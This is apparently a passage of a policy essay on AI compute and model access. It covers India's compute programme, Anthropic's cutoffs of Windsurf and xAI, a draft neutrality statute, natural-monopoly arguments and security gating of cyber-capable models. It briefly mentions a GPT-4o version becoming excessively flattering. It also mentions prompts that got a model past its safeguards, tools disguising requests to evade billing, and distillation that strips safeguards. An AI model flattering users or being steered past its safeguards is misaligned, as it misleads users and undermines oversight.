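Governments can also provide computing themselves or pay others to provide it. India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.2 billion, part of it for computing. The mission invites private cloud companies to bid to supply chips and offers the computing to startups, researchers and students through a public portal. By late 2025 the programme had more than 38,000 chips. The average price was about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar, and the government paid up to 40% of the cost for eligible users.

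Under this arrangement, no regulator has to inspect Elm's contracts or decide what its lab needs. The suppliers take part voluntarily and know what they will earn. A researcher who could never sign a three-year commitment can get a few chips for a few weeks.

However, a public programme doesn't immediately create more chips. If a government rented ten of Elm's 100 units, the other customers would have only 90 to share. Supply grows only if the government's contracts lead companies to build more data centres and chips are available to fill them.

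Officials must also decide who gets chips first. Sarvam AI, which the Indian government selected to build a foundation model, received 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 chips for six months. The same chips could have supplied 512 research groups with eight each. Concentrating them may be the only way to train a competitive model, but it means the government chooses which company can compete. India could reduce the risk of favouritism by publishing its criteria and the size of each award.

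India's programme is also small beside the largest private data centres, some of which hold several times as many chips. Public compute on this scale can help universities and small developers a great deal, but a company trying to match the most advanced AI models would still need a private supplier.

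## Fair access to frontier models

Most application makers could not afford to train a frontier model even if they could get the chips, so they rent one from its developer. The developer can end the arrangement quickly, as the coding company Windsurf learned in June 2025.

### How Windsurf lost Claude

Windsurf sells a coding agent, a program that writes and edits software on request. By April 2025 the company had annual recurring revenue of $100 million, and in early May the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for $3 billion. Less than a month later, as Ramzanali and Rajan recount, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would cut off the company's access to Claude within five days.

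Windsurf lost nearly all the capacity it bought directly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) describes how Windsurf responded. Windsurf found some Claude capacity at other companies hosting the models, but not enough at such short notice. It removed Claude from its free plan, invited users to connect their own Anthropic accounts, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. It also said it had always been willing to pay Anthropic.

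Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also cited limited computing resources.

Some frustrated users left for Windsurf's competitors. OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf then fell through. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, a competing maker of coding agents, bought the rest of the company. On 16 July, two days after that sale was announced, Windsurf said that paying users had direct access to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. The timing suggests that Anthropic cared more about who would own Windsurf than about the shortage of computing capacity.

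### Cursor, xAI and SpaceX

Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access in August 2025. In January 2026, engineers at xAI found that Claude had stopped working for them inside Cursor, the coding tool they used to develop xAI's products. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* quotes a memo in which xAI co-founder Tony Wu said he had heard from Cursor that Anthropic was applying a new policy to all its major competitors. Anthropic kept supplying Cursor and blocked only some of Cursor's customers.

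In August SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, bought Cursor for $60 billion. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts with OpenAI before, so it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI gave Cursor the maximum notice, until 12 November, but no new models in the meantime.

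Anthropic took the opposite course this time. The State of AI reports that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing for Claude in Cursor within hours. OpenAI then extended its deadline and never cut off Cursor, which is now called Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement that covers its latest models and adds protections on how SpaceX may use their outputs.

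### The draft neutrality law

Ramzanali and Rajan proposed their neutrality rule in January 2026, with Windsurf as the main example. Their sample statute has these parts:

- **The general ban.** A provider may not discriminate unjustly or unreasonably between "similarly situated customers". The ban covers prices, discounts and free trials, as well as access, speed, usage limits, reliability and the versions of a model that each customer can use. The wording follows section 202 of the Communications Act.
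- **Affiliated customers.** The ban applies even where the favoured customer belongs to the provider, invests in it, has received investment from it or is its partner.
- **Specific practices.** A provider may not bundle a model with a product that the model does not need, or favour affiliates when computing is scarce. It may not charge customers for switching to another model or using several at once. It may not use an application maker's private business information to compete with that application. Nor may it make access conditional on any of these practices.
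- **Published terms.** A provider must post all its prices on its website, along with its policies on refusing service, on quality and on who gets priority.
- **Exceptions.** A provider need not serve companies that a foreign adversary controls, or those on American sanctions and security lists. Further exceptions cover legal obligations, fraud, other illegal activity and security incidents.

Providers could still charge more for faster service. The draft leaves open who would enforce the law, but suggests the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the FCC or a new agency, perhaps alongside state attorneys general and private lawsuits. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer an act of Congress to an FTC rule, which would surely be challenged in court, and to antitrust suits, which would have to be brought against one developer at a time.

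The proposal has since gained some support but is not law. Ramzanali and former FCC chairman Wheeler argue in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026) that a provider should not be able to cut off a customer for competing with it elsewhere. They note that the European Commission recently decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act to generative AI services.

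### Would the draft have protected Windsurf?

Ramzanali and Rajan think it would have, and they are probably right. Anthropic kept selling Claude to Cursor, which made a similar product and had also taken money from OpenAI, whose startup fund led an $8 million investment in Cursor in 2023. If the two were similarly situated, Anthropic needed a good reason to treat them differently.

But the draft never defines "similarly situated". Anthropic could have replied that a small investment by OpenAI is very different from ownership, which might let OpenAI see what Windsurf's users asked Claude and how it answered. This concern is legitimate, but a contract could have addressed much of it by restricting what Windsurf passed to its new owner. OpenAI's December agreement with SpaceX shows that even companies that have spent a year fighting in court can agree on such protections.

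The computing shortage is a weaker defence. A provider short of chips would normally reduce service to many customers, but Windsurf lost nearly all its access to Claude. Windsurf's users could also keep using Claude through their own accounts, which still required Anthropic's chips. Before rejecting this defence, a regulator would still need to know how much capacity Anthropic had and which other customers it cut back.

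The draft's biggest omission is a notice period. Windsurf had less than a week to replace its main model, and no agency could have decided a complaint by then. If the law had required 90 days' notice, Windsurf would have kept Claude into September, by which time OpenAI's purchase had collapsed and Anthropic had restored access. Cursor had eleven weeks' notice plus an extension, and the parties used the time to reach a deal. Two cases are weak evidence, but a notice rule would impose little burden, and neither dispute would have led to a cut-off if one had been in force.

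Cursor's dispute with OpenAI would also have been a harder case under the general ban. OpenAI was reacting to how the new owner's companies had behaved, a better reason than competition alone. The draft's exceptions include fraud and illegal activity but not breach of contract, so OpenAI would have had to argue that a customer with such an owner was not similarly situated to others.

The wording has several other problems:

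- Ramzanali and Rajan want the rule to cover a provider's own products, but the draft bans discrimination between "customers". Claude Code is a product of Anthropic, not a customer, so a court might find that the law stops Anthropic from favouring a startup it has invested in but not from favouring itself.
- The exception for fraud and security says that nothing in the law requires a provider to "protect against" them. The drafters surely meant that a provider may refuse service in order to protect against them.
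- The definition of a foundation model covers any software component that uses AI, including statistical techniques, to turn inputs into outputs. An email spam filter would qualify.

The last problem matters more because the draft has no size threshold. All three would be easy to fix, but "similarly situated" would be harder, because defining it means deciding whether competing with the provider, or belonging to a competitor, can ever justify worse treatment.

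### Can developers replace a model?

The case for neutrality assumes that application makers depend on models they cannot easily replace. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that nine in ten companies in Y Combinator's summer 2025 intake built their products around AI, and that nearly all of them depended on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Ramzanali and Rajan put those three companies' share of 2025 spending on model APIs at 88%.

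Dependence on three suppliers is different from dependence on one, because a developer that keeps several models connected can change its default quickly. In 2025 Windsurf could steer users to Gemini within days, and its product now offers more than 20 models. Cursor was already selling access to Grok 4.5, which it had helped to build, when OpenAI announced its withdrawal.

But its customers may not be willing to switch models. Suppose Birch's drafting software offers Alder's model and two others, and 25 of Birch's 100 customers insist on Alder's because it handles tax clauses better. If Alder cuts Birch off and those 25 leave, Birch loses $750 a month. It survives, so it has no case under *Bronner*, but it might stay out of a market that Alder wants for fear of being cut off.

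Letting customers connect their own accounts only partly solves the problem. The analyst firm IDC (2026) pointed out that Cursor would then no longer manage model choice, billing and integration for its users. It also expected Cursor to depend more on Anthropic if OpenAI left. Each refusal makes the remaining suppliers more important, so an application maker that can easily survive losing one supplier may be in serious trouble if it loses two.

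Most developers could replace any single model at some cost, so essential-facilities law is the wrong tool. Whether that cost justifies a neutrality rule depends partly on whether the number of good suppliers is likely to shrink.

### The natural-monopoly argument

If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and two firms would divide that quantity into Q₁ and Q₂, a market is a natural monopoly, cheapest for one firm to serve, when:

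C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Economists call costs subadditive when one firm can supply a whole market for less than two or more firms could. Suppose training a model costs a fixed amount F and each answer costs c. One developer then spends F + cQ to supply all Q answers the market demands, while two developers spend 2F + cQ because each has to train a model. The second F is wasted from society's point of view, and if the two compete until the price falls to c, neither recovers its training cost.

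Tejas Narechania argued in a 2022 article that machine learning fits this pattern because the average cost of an answer falls as a model answers more questions. He added that the first product in a market gets data from its users before any competitor does, and that this data improves the product, which attracts more users and yields more data. He and Sitaraman later based their case for regulating AI partly on this analysis. In a 2023 paper for Brookings, Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek also found a "strong tendency towards market concentration" in foundation models. Ramzanali and Rajan attribute that tendency to scarce data and chips as well as high fixed costs.

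The inequality alone is weak evidence of a natural monopoly. If c is constant, it holds whenever F is above zero, so accounting software and novels would count as natural monopolies too. The case depends on how large F is compared with the market and whether c stays constant. A developer that has filled its data centres may have to pay much more to produce its next million answers, and a second developer with spare chips could then supply them more cheaply.

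### Goldstein and Salib's reply

The main answer to this argument is Goldstein and Salib's *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), which begins with the size of F. They suggest that a leading model might cost $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run, and bring in more than $10 billion. One developer could then serve the market for $6 billion, two could do it for $7 billion, and five could do it for $10 billion, although competition would probably lower revenue and leave room for fewer. If training cost $5 billion instead, the same market would support only one. Their argument therefore depends on the market growing about as fast as training costs.

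Goldstein and Salib also expect fast followers to keep catching up cheaply. OpenAI spent about $100 million on training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million, although that figure excludes the cost of the research behind it. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. They add that returns to scale diminish steeply. If ten times as much training compute cuts a model's errors by only 11%, a competitor with a tenth of the budget makes only about 12% more errors than the leader.

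The estimate that the cost of matching a model halves every eight months suggests that followers would need longer than the six months described to catch up cheaply. A model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $600 million to match in six months and $125 million in two years. A follower that wants to catch up cheaply within six months has to accept a somewhat weaker model or learn from the leader's outputs.

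Goldstein and Salib's answer on user data is more convincing. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Progress depends more on how well engineers design the problems and virtual environments than on how many people use the product. Training too much on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data may matter again when models learn jobs they can't practise in a virtual environment, such as an electrician's.

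Finally, Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power is useful. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, showed that firms innovate most when they face real competition but can still profit from a lead. A developer that earns high profits for a few months, until followers arrive, has a reason to keep investing. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the best policy for now may be to do nothing, even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly.

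This is in some tension with another part of their essay, which describes a future where competition leaves AI companies with profit margins of about 1%. Margins that thin would give developers little reward for taking expensive risks.

More importantly, Goldstein and Salib mostly object to utility regulation in which a government accepts a single dominant firm and sets its prices and quality. A neutrality rule does neither. They also deliberately leave out how vertical integration affects market power, which is the problem Ramzanali and Rajan want to solve. Anthropic and OpenAI could compete fiercely to build the best model while each favours its own coding tool over rivals' tools.

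They also point out that models differ, so some people prefer Claude for programming and others prefer ChatGPT. These differences make a single monopoly less likely, but they make each model harder to replace for customers who prefer it.

### What the 2026 market suggests

Goldstein and Salib put open-weight models about six months behind the frontier in early 2026, and many of them are free to download. Closed models still take about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, according to the Brookings figures cited earlier, so they earn about six times as much per unit of usage as open ones. Customers would have little reason to pay for newer models if six-month-old ones were good enough for most purposes. Harder tasks and better service must explain part of the difference in revenue, but many customers evidently consider the latest models worth a lot more.

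However, the number of strong suppliers has not fallen. IDC reported in September 2026 that a meaningful number of programmers using Cursor had adopted SpaceX's Grok 4.6, and IDC thought the industry underestimated the model. SpaceX's success is little evidence that a startup could do the same, since SpaceX could spend $60 billion to buy Cursor and its customers.

The strongest reason to doubt that followers will always catch up is that AI now helps to build AI. Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding* reports that when Anthropic blocked xAI, Wu told his staff to expect a loss of productivity, but added that "it rly pushes us to develop our own coding product / models". An Anthropic spokesperson said OpenAI's engineers had also been using Claude Code. If a company's best model speeds up its research, keeping that model from competitors could lengthen its lead.

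Suppose a follower is six months behind Alder and both progress at the same pace. Alder then develops a model that doubles the speed of its research, and keeps it for itself. A year later Alder has made two years' progress and the follower one, so the follower is 18 months behind. If Alder sold the model to everybody, the follower would speed up too and the gap would grow much less. Ramzanali and Rajan raise the extreme case, in which models can improve themselves better than people can improve them, and say it is unclear whether firms would keep overtaking one another.

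The evidence so far supports Goldstein and Salib's argument against natural monopoly, since several companies still compete at the frontier. It gives less support to their assumption that temporary leads are harmless because competitors catch up quickly.

### Why short leads may still matter

Ramzanali and Rajan use the term "serial monopoly" for a market that one company after another dominates. They argue that it can harm application makers more than an ordinary monopoly does, because small time advantages compound when technology changes quickly.

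Alder and one competitor might take turns releasing the best model, with a new one every six months. Each might keep its new model for its own drafting software for three months before selling access to Birch. If Birch permanently lost a tenth of its remaining customers during each wait, its original 100 would fall to 81 after a year and 53 after three years. Birch would struggle to prove a monopoly against either developer because neither would have led for more than six months at a time.

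The result depends heavily on the assumption that customers never return. If most came back as soon as Birch got the new model, Birch would recover between delays. Companies that have trained hundreds of lawyers to use one product and stored their documents in it are unlikely to switch twice a year, but a hobbyist choosing between coding tools might switch every week.

This argument is a good reason for a rule that does not wait for proof of lasting monopoly, but a weaker reason for making developers sell at a low price, because the prospect of a few profitable months still helps fund the next model. Under the draft, Alder can charge Birch a high price as long as it treats its own software the same way.

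### Too little capacity at launch

A new model often attracts more demand than its developer can serve. The draft forbids Alder from favouring its affiliates when it rations computing capacity. Alder may otherwise use any method open to a cloud company in a shortage, provided it publishes its policy.

A regulator can test whether a shortage is real by checking whether it also affects Alder's own users. Anthropic's shortages in 2026 affected its own subscribers. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes a customer on the $20 plan who lost Claude Code within days of subscribing, before Anthropic rented SpaceX's entire Colossus 1 data centre and relaxed its limits. A developer that restricts its own paying users probably has a real shortage. If Alder's drafting software ran at full speed while Birch's requests timed out, the regulator would have good reason to suspect discrimination.

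A simple version of the rule would let Alder ration requests by any method, as long as it applied the same method to its own software, and would require it to report how many requests it turned away from its own software and from outside customers.

### Who gets the new model first

The draft prohibits providers from discriminating through "version availability", among other things. A three-month head start for Alder's own software would therefore be unlawful if the law covers Alder's own products. OpenAI's plan to leave Cursor on older models during the notice period would also be unlawful, unless OpenAI could show that its distrust of SpaceX was reasonable.

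Alder needs to test an unfinished model somewhere, and its own software is the obvious place. Forbidding that would make the model worse for everyone. But a law could distinguish testing from selling by letting Alder's employees and a limited group of volunteers use the model early, while requiring Alder to offer it to paying customers and through the API on the same day. The law would need to cap the number of volunteers so that Alder couldn't give large numbers of customers early access by classifying them as testers.

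Same-day access may still leave Birch behind. If Alder's drafting team has spent two months adapting its software to the new model, Birch will need time to do the same work. Alder could reduce this advantage by giving outside developers the technical documentation and a test version a few weeks before launch. That would also reveal its plans to competitors, a real drawback in a market where a lead lasts months. Four weeks' notice for everyone would be a reasonable compromise for routine releases. A model that its developer considers too dangerous to release raises separate questions.

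### Discounts that only one customer can use

As under common carriage, a volume discount is suspect if only the provider's own business is big enough to get it. Suppose Alder, a model provider, charges applications with more than 500,000 customers $25 per customer instead of $40, and only its own software is that big. If serving a large application saves Alder $2 per customer, a $2 discount is fair and the other $13 is a preference for itself. The draft does not explain how to distinguish a fair discount from a preference. A good test would require Alder to show its savings whenever only its own products or affiliates qualify for the discount.

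Flat-rate subscriptions cause a similar problem. Anthropic sells a $200-a-month plan that includes Claude Code, while makers of outside coding tools normally pay for each request through the API. One programmer quoted by VentureBeat said that a month of Claude Code use could easily cost more than $1,000 at API prices. Outside tools such as OpenCode avoided API charges by disguising their requests as coming from Claude Code, until Anthropic blocked them in January 2026.

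Anthropic said that these outside coding tools caused bugs it could not diagnose. It also had a plausible commercial reason to restrict them. They could run all night without the speed limits built into Claude Code, and a flat price works only if most subscribers use much less than the maximum. But Anthropic could have limited each subscriber's usage, whatever tool they chose. A neutrality rule should probably require that, since a usage limit addresses the cost without restricting which coding tool people use.

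OpenCode launched its own $200 plan and announced that it would work with OpenAI to let people use their OpenAI subscriptions inside it. Competition between model developers therefore solved part of the problem within days, as Goldstein and Salib might have predicted. It worked because OpenAI wanted Anthropic's customers. If the leading developers all decided to reserve flat rates for their own tools, OpenCode could not make a similar arrangement with any of them.

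### Contracts that forbid competition

Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted by VentureBeat, forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Read literally, the ban covers almost every coding tool that runs on Claude, because Anthropic also sells a coding tool. Anthropic supplies Cursor, so it does not enforce the ban that way, but the clause lets it choose which competitors to tolerate.

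A neutrality rule handles such clauses badly. If Alder barred every customer from competing with any of its products, it would be treating them all alike, and Birch would still lose access. The rule would help only if Alder enforced the clause against Birch but not against a similar company. Ramzanali and Wheeler want to stop providers from cutting off customers that compete in other markets, but the draft would need an explicit provision to do that.

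The law should treat the main uses separately:

| What the customer does | Should Alder be able to forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Sells an application that competes with Alder's | No. Otherwise Alder could end the access duty whenever it entered a new market |
| Trains a competing model on Alder's outputs | Usually yes, because it lets competitors copy what Alder spent money to develop |
| Compares Alder's model with its own | No, within ordinary usage limits. Buyers benefit from honest comparisons |
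| Uses the model to write software for its own AI research | Probably not, though this is the hardest case |

OpenAI's tests of Claude belong in the third row. Anthropic considered them a breach of its terms, but they included checks on how models respond to safety problems, which other developers and the public have an interest in.

xAI's use of Claude belongs in the fourth. Anthropic's best argument is that it would be helping a competitor build the very product it sells. Wu's memo also gives some support to the view that a refusal encourages investment, since xAI took it as a push to build its own coding models. But xAI had the money to do that. A new company with 20 engineers would have to write its training software with weaker tools than the incumbents use, and if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all imposed the same restriction, it could not use any of their models.

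Such terms therefore weaken the best argument against regulating the model market. Goldstein and Salib's argument depends on new companies being able to follow the leaders cheaply, and the leaders' contracts can make that more expensive. The draft could limit this effect by letting Alder ban competitors from training on its model's outputs, but not from using the model for ordinary programming. Alder would have trouble telling the two uses apart, so it would need the right to audit large accounts or suspend one when it had evidence of copying.

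## Security limits on a duty to supply advanced models

An audit can catch a customer that copied Alder's model, and a court can make that customer pay, but neither would undo the harm if a customer used the model to break into a hospital's computers. Carriers could always refuse dangerous cargo, and they could usually inspect it first. Alder often can't tell what a request is for, because a bank checking its payment software for flaws and a thief looking for a way in may ask for the same thing. Cedar's gambling adverts were simpler because everyone knew what Cedar wanted to do.

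Any duty to supply the strongest models therefore needs a security exception. An exception that is too narrow would force Alder to serve some thieves, while one that is too broad would let it refuse any customer it does not want.

### Who could use the strongest models in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not offer it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

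On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the criterion that a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic, in most cases affecting more than 100 million people. The criterion is sensible, but a utility that Anthropic left out could not check how the company had applied it.

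A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The department's letter gave no specific reasons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to act (Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*) and no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

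Some early testers kept the older Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names the American companies Cisco and Dragos among them, and reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access. Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one, according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations, all of them American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

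OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 models to "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted customers' names and officials gave feedback. Neither OpenAI nor the government published any criteria. After further government testing, OpenAI set the general release for 9 July.

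A White House official then told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide on releases. A customer left off the list therefore had nobody to complain to, because OpenAI could blame the government's request and the government could say OpenAI had made the choice.

### The case for freedom to refuse

Suppose Rowan, a large Dutch bank, asks the AI firm Alder for a model that finds security flaws. Access would save Rowan $2 million in expected losses, but an impostor using Rowan's name could do $1 billion of damage. Supplying the model is worthwhile only if the chance that the applicant is an impostor is below about 0.2%. It would be reckless for a law to make Alder serve every applicant unless it could prove the applicant was probably dangerous.

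After Alder closes an impostor's account, the impostor still knows the flaws it has already found. A government may know something Alder doesn't, such as that a foreign intelligence service controls an ordinary-looking company, and may be unable to publish the evidence. Governments sometimes have to act before anyone has finished checking the facts. Anthropic itself thinks that no developer can yet make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass.

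But Alder's own interests will rarely lead it to apply the 0.2% threshold. If it would earn $100,000 from Rowan and have to pay for the whole $1 billion of damage, it would refuse at any risk above 0.01%, and so turn away many harmless banks. If it expected to pay only $20 million, it would accept risks of up to 0.5% and supply some customers it should refuse. The risks of reckless supply and of unjustified refusals are both reasons for someone other than Alder to set the standard.

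The June order shows how hard it is to judge a threat quickly. Amazon's researchers had found that the right prompts could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order kept very little from attackers.

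A short suspension while experts checked Amazon's report would have been easier to defend than excluding people by nationality, since an American criminal could have used the same technique. The episode led to a new safeguard that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though Anthropic says it also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

### The case against choosing the defenders

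By May, large American banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had found, while banks in the euro area had no access (The Star's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026)). Seers reports in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that few banks in Britain had access in July, and that those were mainly the British operations of American lenders. British banks therefore had to compete at home with American banks that could protect themselves better.

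Defenders of selective supply can reply that the excluded banks were in little extra danger as long as no criminals had Mythos either. Rowan would also benefit when Glasswing partners such as Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repaired software that Rowan uses. Frank Elderson, a senior banking supervisor at the European Central Bank (ECB), said that lack of access was no excuse for inaction, since banks can do a lot without the model.

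The reply holds for a few weeks but weakens over time. In June Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview. Refusing access delays attackers, but the delay helps only defenders who can search their own systems first. Rowan would have to find the flaws in its payment software without the model.

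Selective supply also makes access depend on diplomatic influence. According to *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*, Japan's three largest banks put their case to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and their government also lobbied for them. A small bank in a country with less influence could not expect such a meeting.

Commercial motives are difficult to rule out. Four of the eleven named Glasswing partners were Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and all four companies have invested in Anthropic. They also make products that much of the world depends on, so a neutral expert would probably have chosen them too. Anthropic's caution looks mostly genuine, because it gave up general sales of its best model and offered partners up to $100 million in free usage. But the same partners would have suited a developer that only wanted to please its investors.

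Amazon's role in the June order is just as hard to interpret. According to Axios, it took its concerns about Fable to Bessent. Amazon sells its own AI models, but it also owns part of Anthropic and earns money from hosting Claude, so it had a lot to lose from a shutdown. There is no evidence that it acted in bad faith, but another competitor might, and a 90-minute emergency process leaves no time to check whether it has.

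### When copying a model is dangerous

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. Suppose Hazel, a rival developer, sends Alder's model 500,000 difficult programming problems, discards any code that fails its tests, and trains its own model on the rest. Hazel can do this without Alder's weights. Its model probably won't match Alder's at everything, but it can gain much of the Alder model's skill at programming.

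Buying the answers can be very cheap. Developers charge by the token, which is a word or part of one, and Anthropic lists Claude Mythos 5.2 at $40 per million output tokens. At that price, half a million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $100,000, compared with the $500 million Alder spent on training. Hazel would also have to pay for its own training run.

Hazel can copy the abilities of Alder's model without copying its safeguards, which creates a security problem. Some safeguards are separate programs on Alder's servers that check requests and block dangerous answers. Hazel's model would not include these programs, and Hazel could also leave Alder's refusals out of its training data. If Hazel then published its model's weights, nobody could recall them.

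Blocking answers about hacking is only a partial solution. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general strength in programming and reasoning, so a model trained on half a million ordinary programming answers could gain some of that ability too. The quantity and purpose of requests therefore matter as much as their subject. A programmer who asks fifty questions a day is not a threat, even if some of the answers would be useful training data.

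Stopping distillation protects security when the outputs would give Hazel a dangerous ability it could not easily get elsewhere. If Birch wants to train a small model on old lease drafts so that it can stop paying Alder, blocking distillation is exclusionary. Alder may still have a fair commercial objection, but a regulator should not defer to that objection as it would to a security concern.

Alder's security claim would be exposed as false if Alder let a company it has invested in train on the same outputs, or if an open-weight model with the same ability were already available. Even if the danger is real, Alder should try limiting bulk requests and auditing accounts before refusing Hazel altogether.

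### Would better rules help a foreign bank?

Published criteria would give Rowan something to prepare for. Anthropic moved in this direction in October 2026, when it replaced its hand-picked list with three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the requirements:

| Level | Work it allows | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Finding and confirming flaws, analysing malicious software, responding to attacks | No default limit | Two days |
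| Red Team | Authorised simulated attacks and developing the tools for them | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer |
| Specialized | Simulated attacks on critical systems such as power grids or transfers between banks | 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Rowan could apply for the first level with its business registration, a description of its security work and proof of basic precautions. For the second, it would also need evidence such as security certificates and the name of its testing team. The rules list no nationality requirement, a big improvement on June, when Rowan could not have qualified because it is not American. But meeting the criteria for the second level does not guarantee approval, and the rules do not set out how the government judges applicants for the third.

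Someone other than the seller could vet buyers. A company that decides who may buy its product has a conflict of interest, as with Google's certificates for rival Android assistants. The ECB already supervises the cyber risks of the euro area's largest banks, so it could confirm more reliably than Alder that Rowan is genuine and well protected. IEP@BU's *AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response* goes further, proposing that the ECB lead a joint exercise in which banks use Mythos to build better defences.

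At present the ECB can demand that Rowan test its systems but cannot give it the model to test them with, as ActuIA's *AI & Banks* explains. Nor would an ECB certificate bind the American government, whose officials might reasonably worry that a European supervisor would be too generous to European banks. A joint body could reduce that worry, and Anthropic suggested in April that an independent organisation might eventually take over large security projects of this kind. A simpler compromise would be for Alder and the American government to accept the ECB's findings on identity and security, but keep the right to veto access if they have specific evidence of danger.

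Once Rowan passes vetting, a neutrality rule should give it the same model, price and usage limits as JPMorganChase. This would stop Alder from reserving its newest version for a favoured bank, but it would not have helped Rowan in June. If only American organisations can qualify, Alder can treat all qualified customers equally and still exclude every foreign bank. The rule therefore has to cover vetting too, including the evidence required and the time allowed for a decision.

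Reasons and an appeal would help most if Alder had refused Rowan by mistake. Alder might have confused Rowan with another company, or distrusted one contractor whom Rowan could easily keep away from the model. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after only seven days, but Anthropic also decides the second application. Giving full reasons could reveal secret intelligence or teach an impostor how to pass next time. Rowan could instead get a general explanation while an independent reviewer with security clearance sees the evidence. The reviewer would need to decide within days, since a bank that waits six months for the model may suffer the attack it wanted to prevent.

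Delaying general release avoids most of these decisions because everyone eventually gets access. OpenAI's 13-day preview did little lasting harm to customers outside it, but a longer delay could be the worst arrangement for Rowan. If vetted defenders get Alder's model three months before the public, they can use that time to repair their systems. If Rowan is not among them, it gets the model on the same day as criminals and has no time to make repairs first.

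General release may also leave out features Rowan wants. After the June order, Anthropic set Fable 5 to pass blocked cybersecurity requests to an older model, so Rowan's programmers could use Fable for most of their work but its security team could not. Delay works well only if the early group includes most serious defenders, whatever their nationality, and if vetted customers can still get the less restricted version after general release.

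All these rules could fail if the American government ordered Alder to stop supplying models. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft law would not have prevented the June cut-off, because it excuses a provider that is obeying another law. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly objects less to tiers of access than to secret criteria and the lack of recourse.

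A statute could let officials suspend a model immediately but have the suspension expire after 14 days unless they convinced an independent reviewer to extend it. Under such a statute, Commerce could still have acted on the evening of 12 June, but to extend the suspension it would have had to show by 26 June that the technique Amazon found gave attackers something they could not get from other models.

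Rowan would still depend on another country's law. Harriet Rees, whom the British finance ministry appointed to advise on AI in banking, told Reuters in July that Britain should develop its own models and build relationships with AI companies in countries such as France and China. A second supplier would protect Rowan against an American order if that supplier's model could find the same flaws.

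## What should trigger an access duty

A security exception matters only if a developer owes a duty to supply. The trigger is the fact or finding that brings that duty into force. If it is too easy to meet, Alder may have to serve Birch on regulated terms even though Birch could easily buy elsewhere, and if it is too hard to meet, Birch may be out of business before the duty begins.

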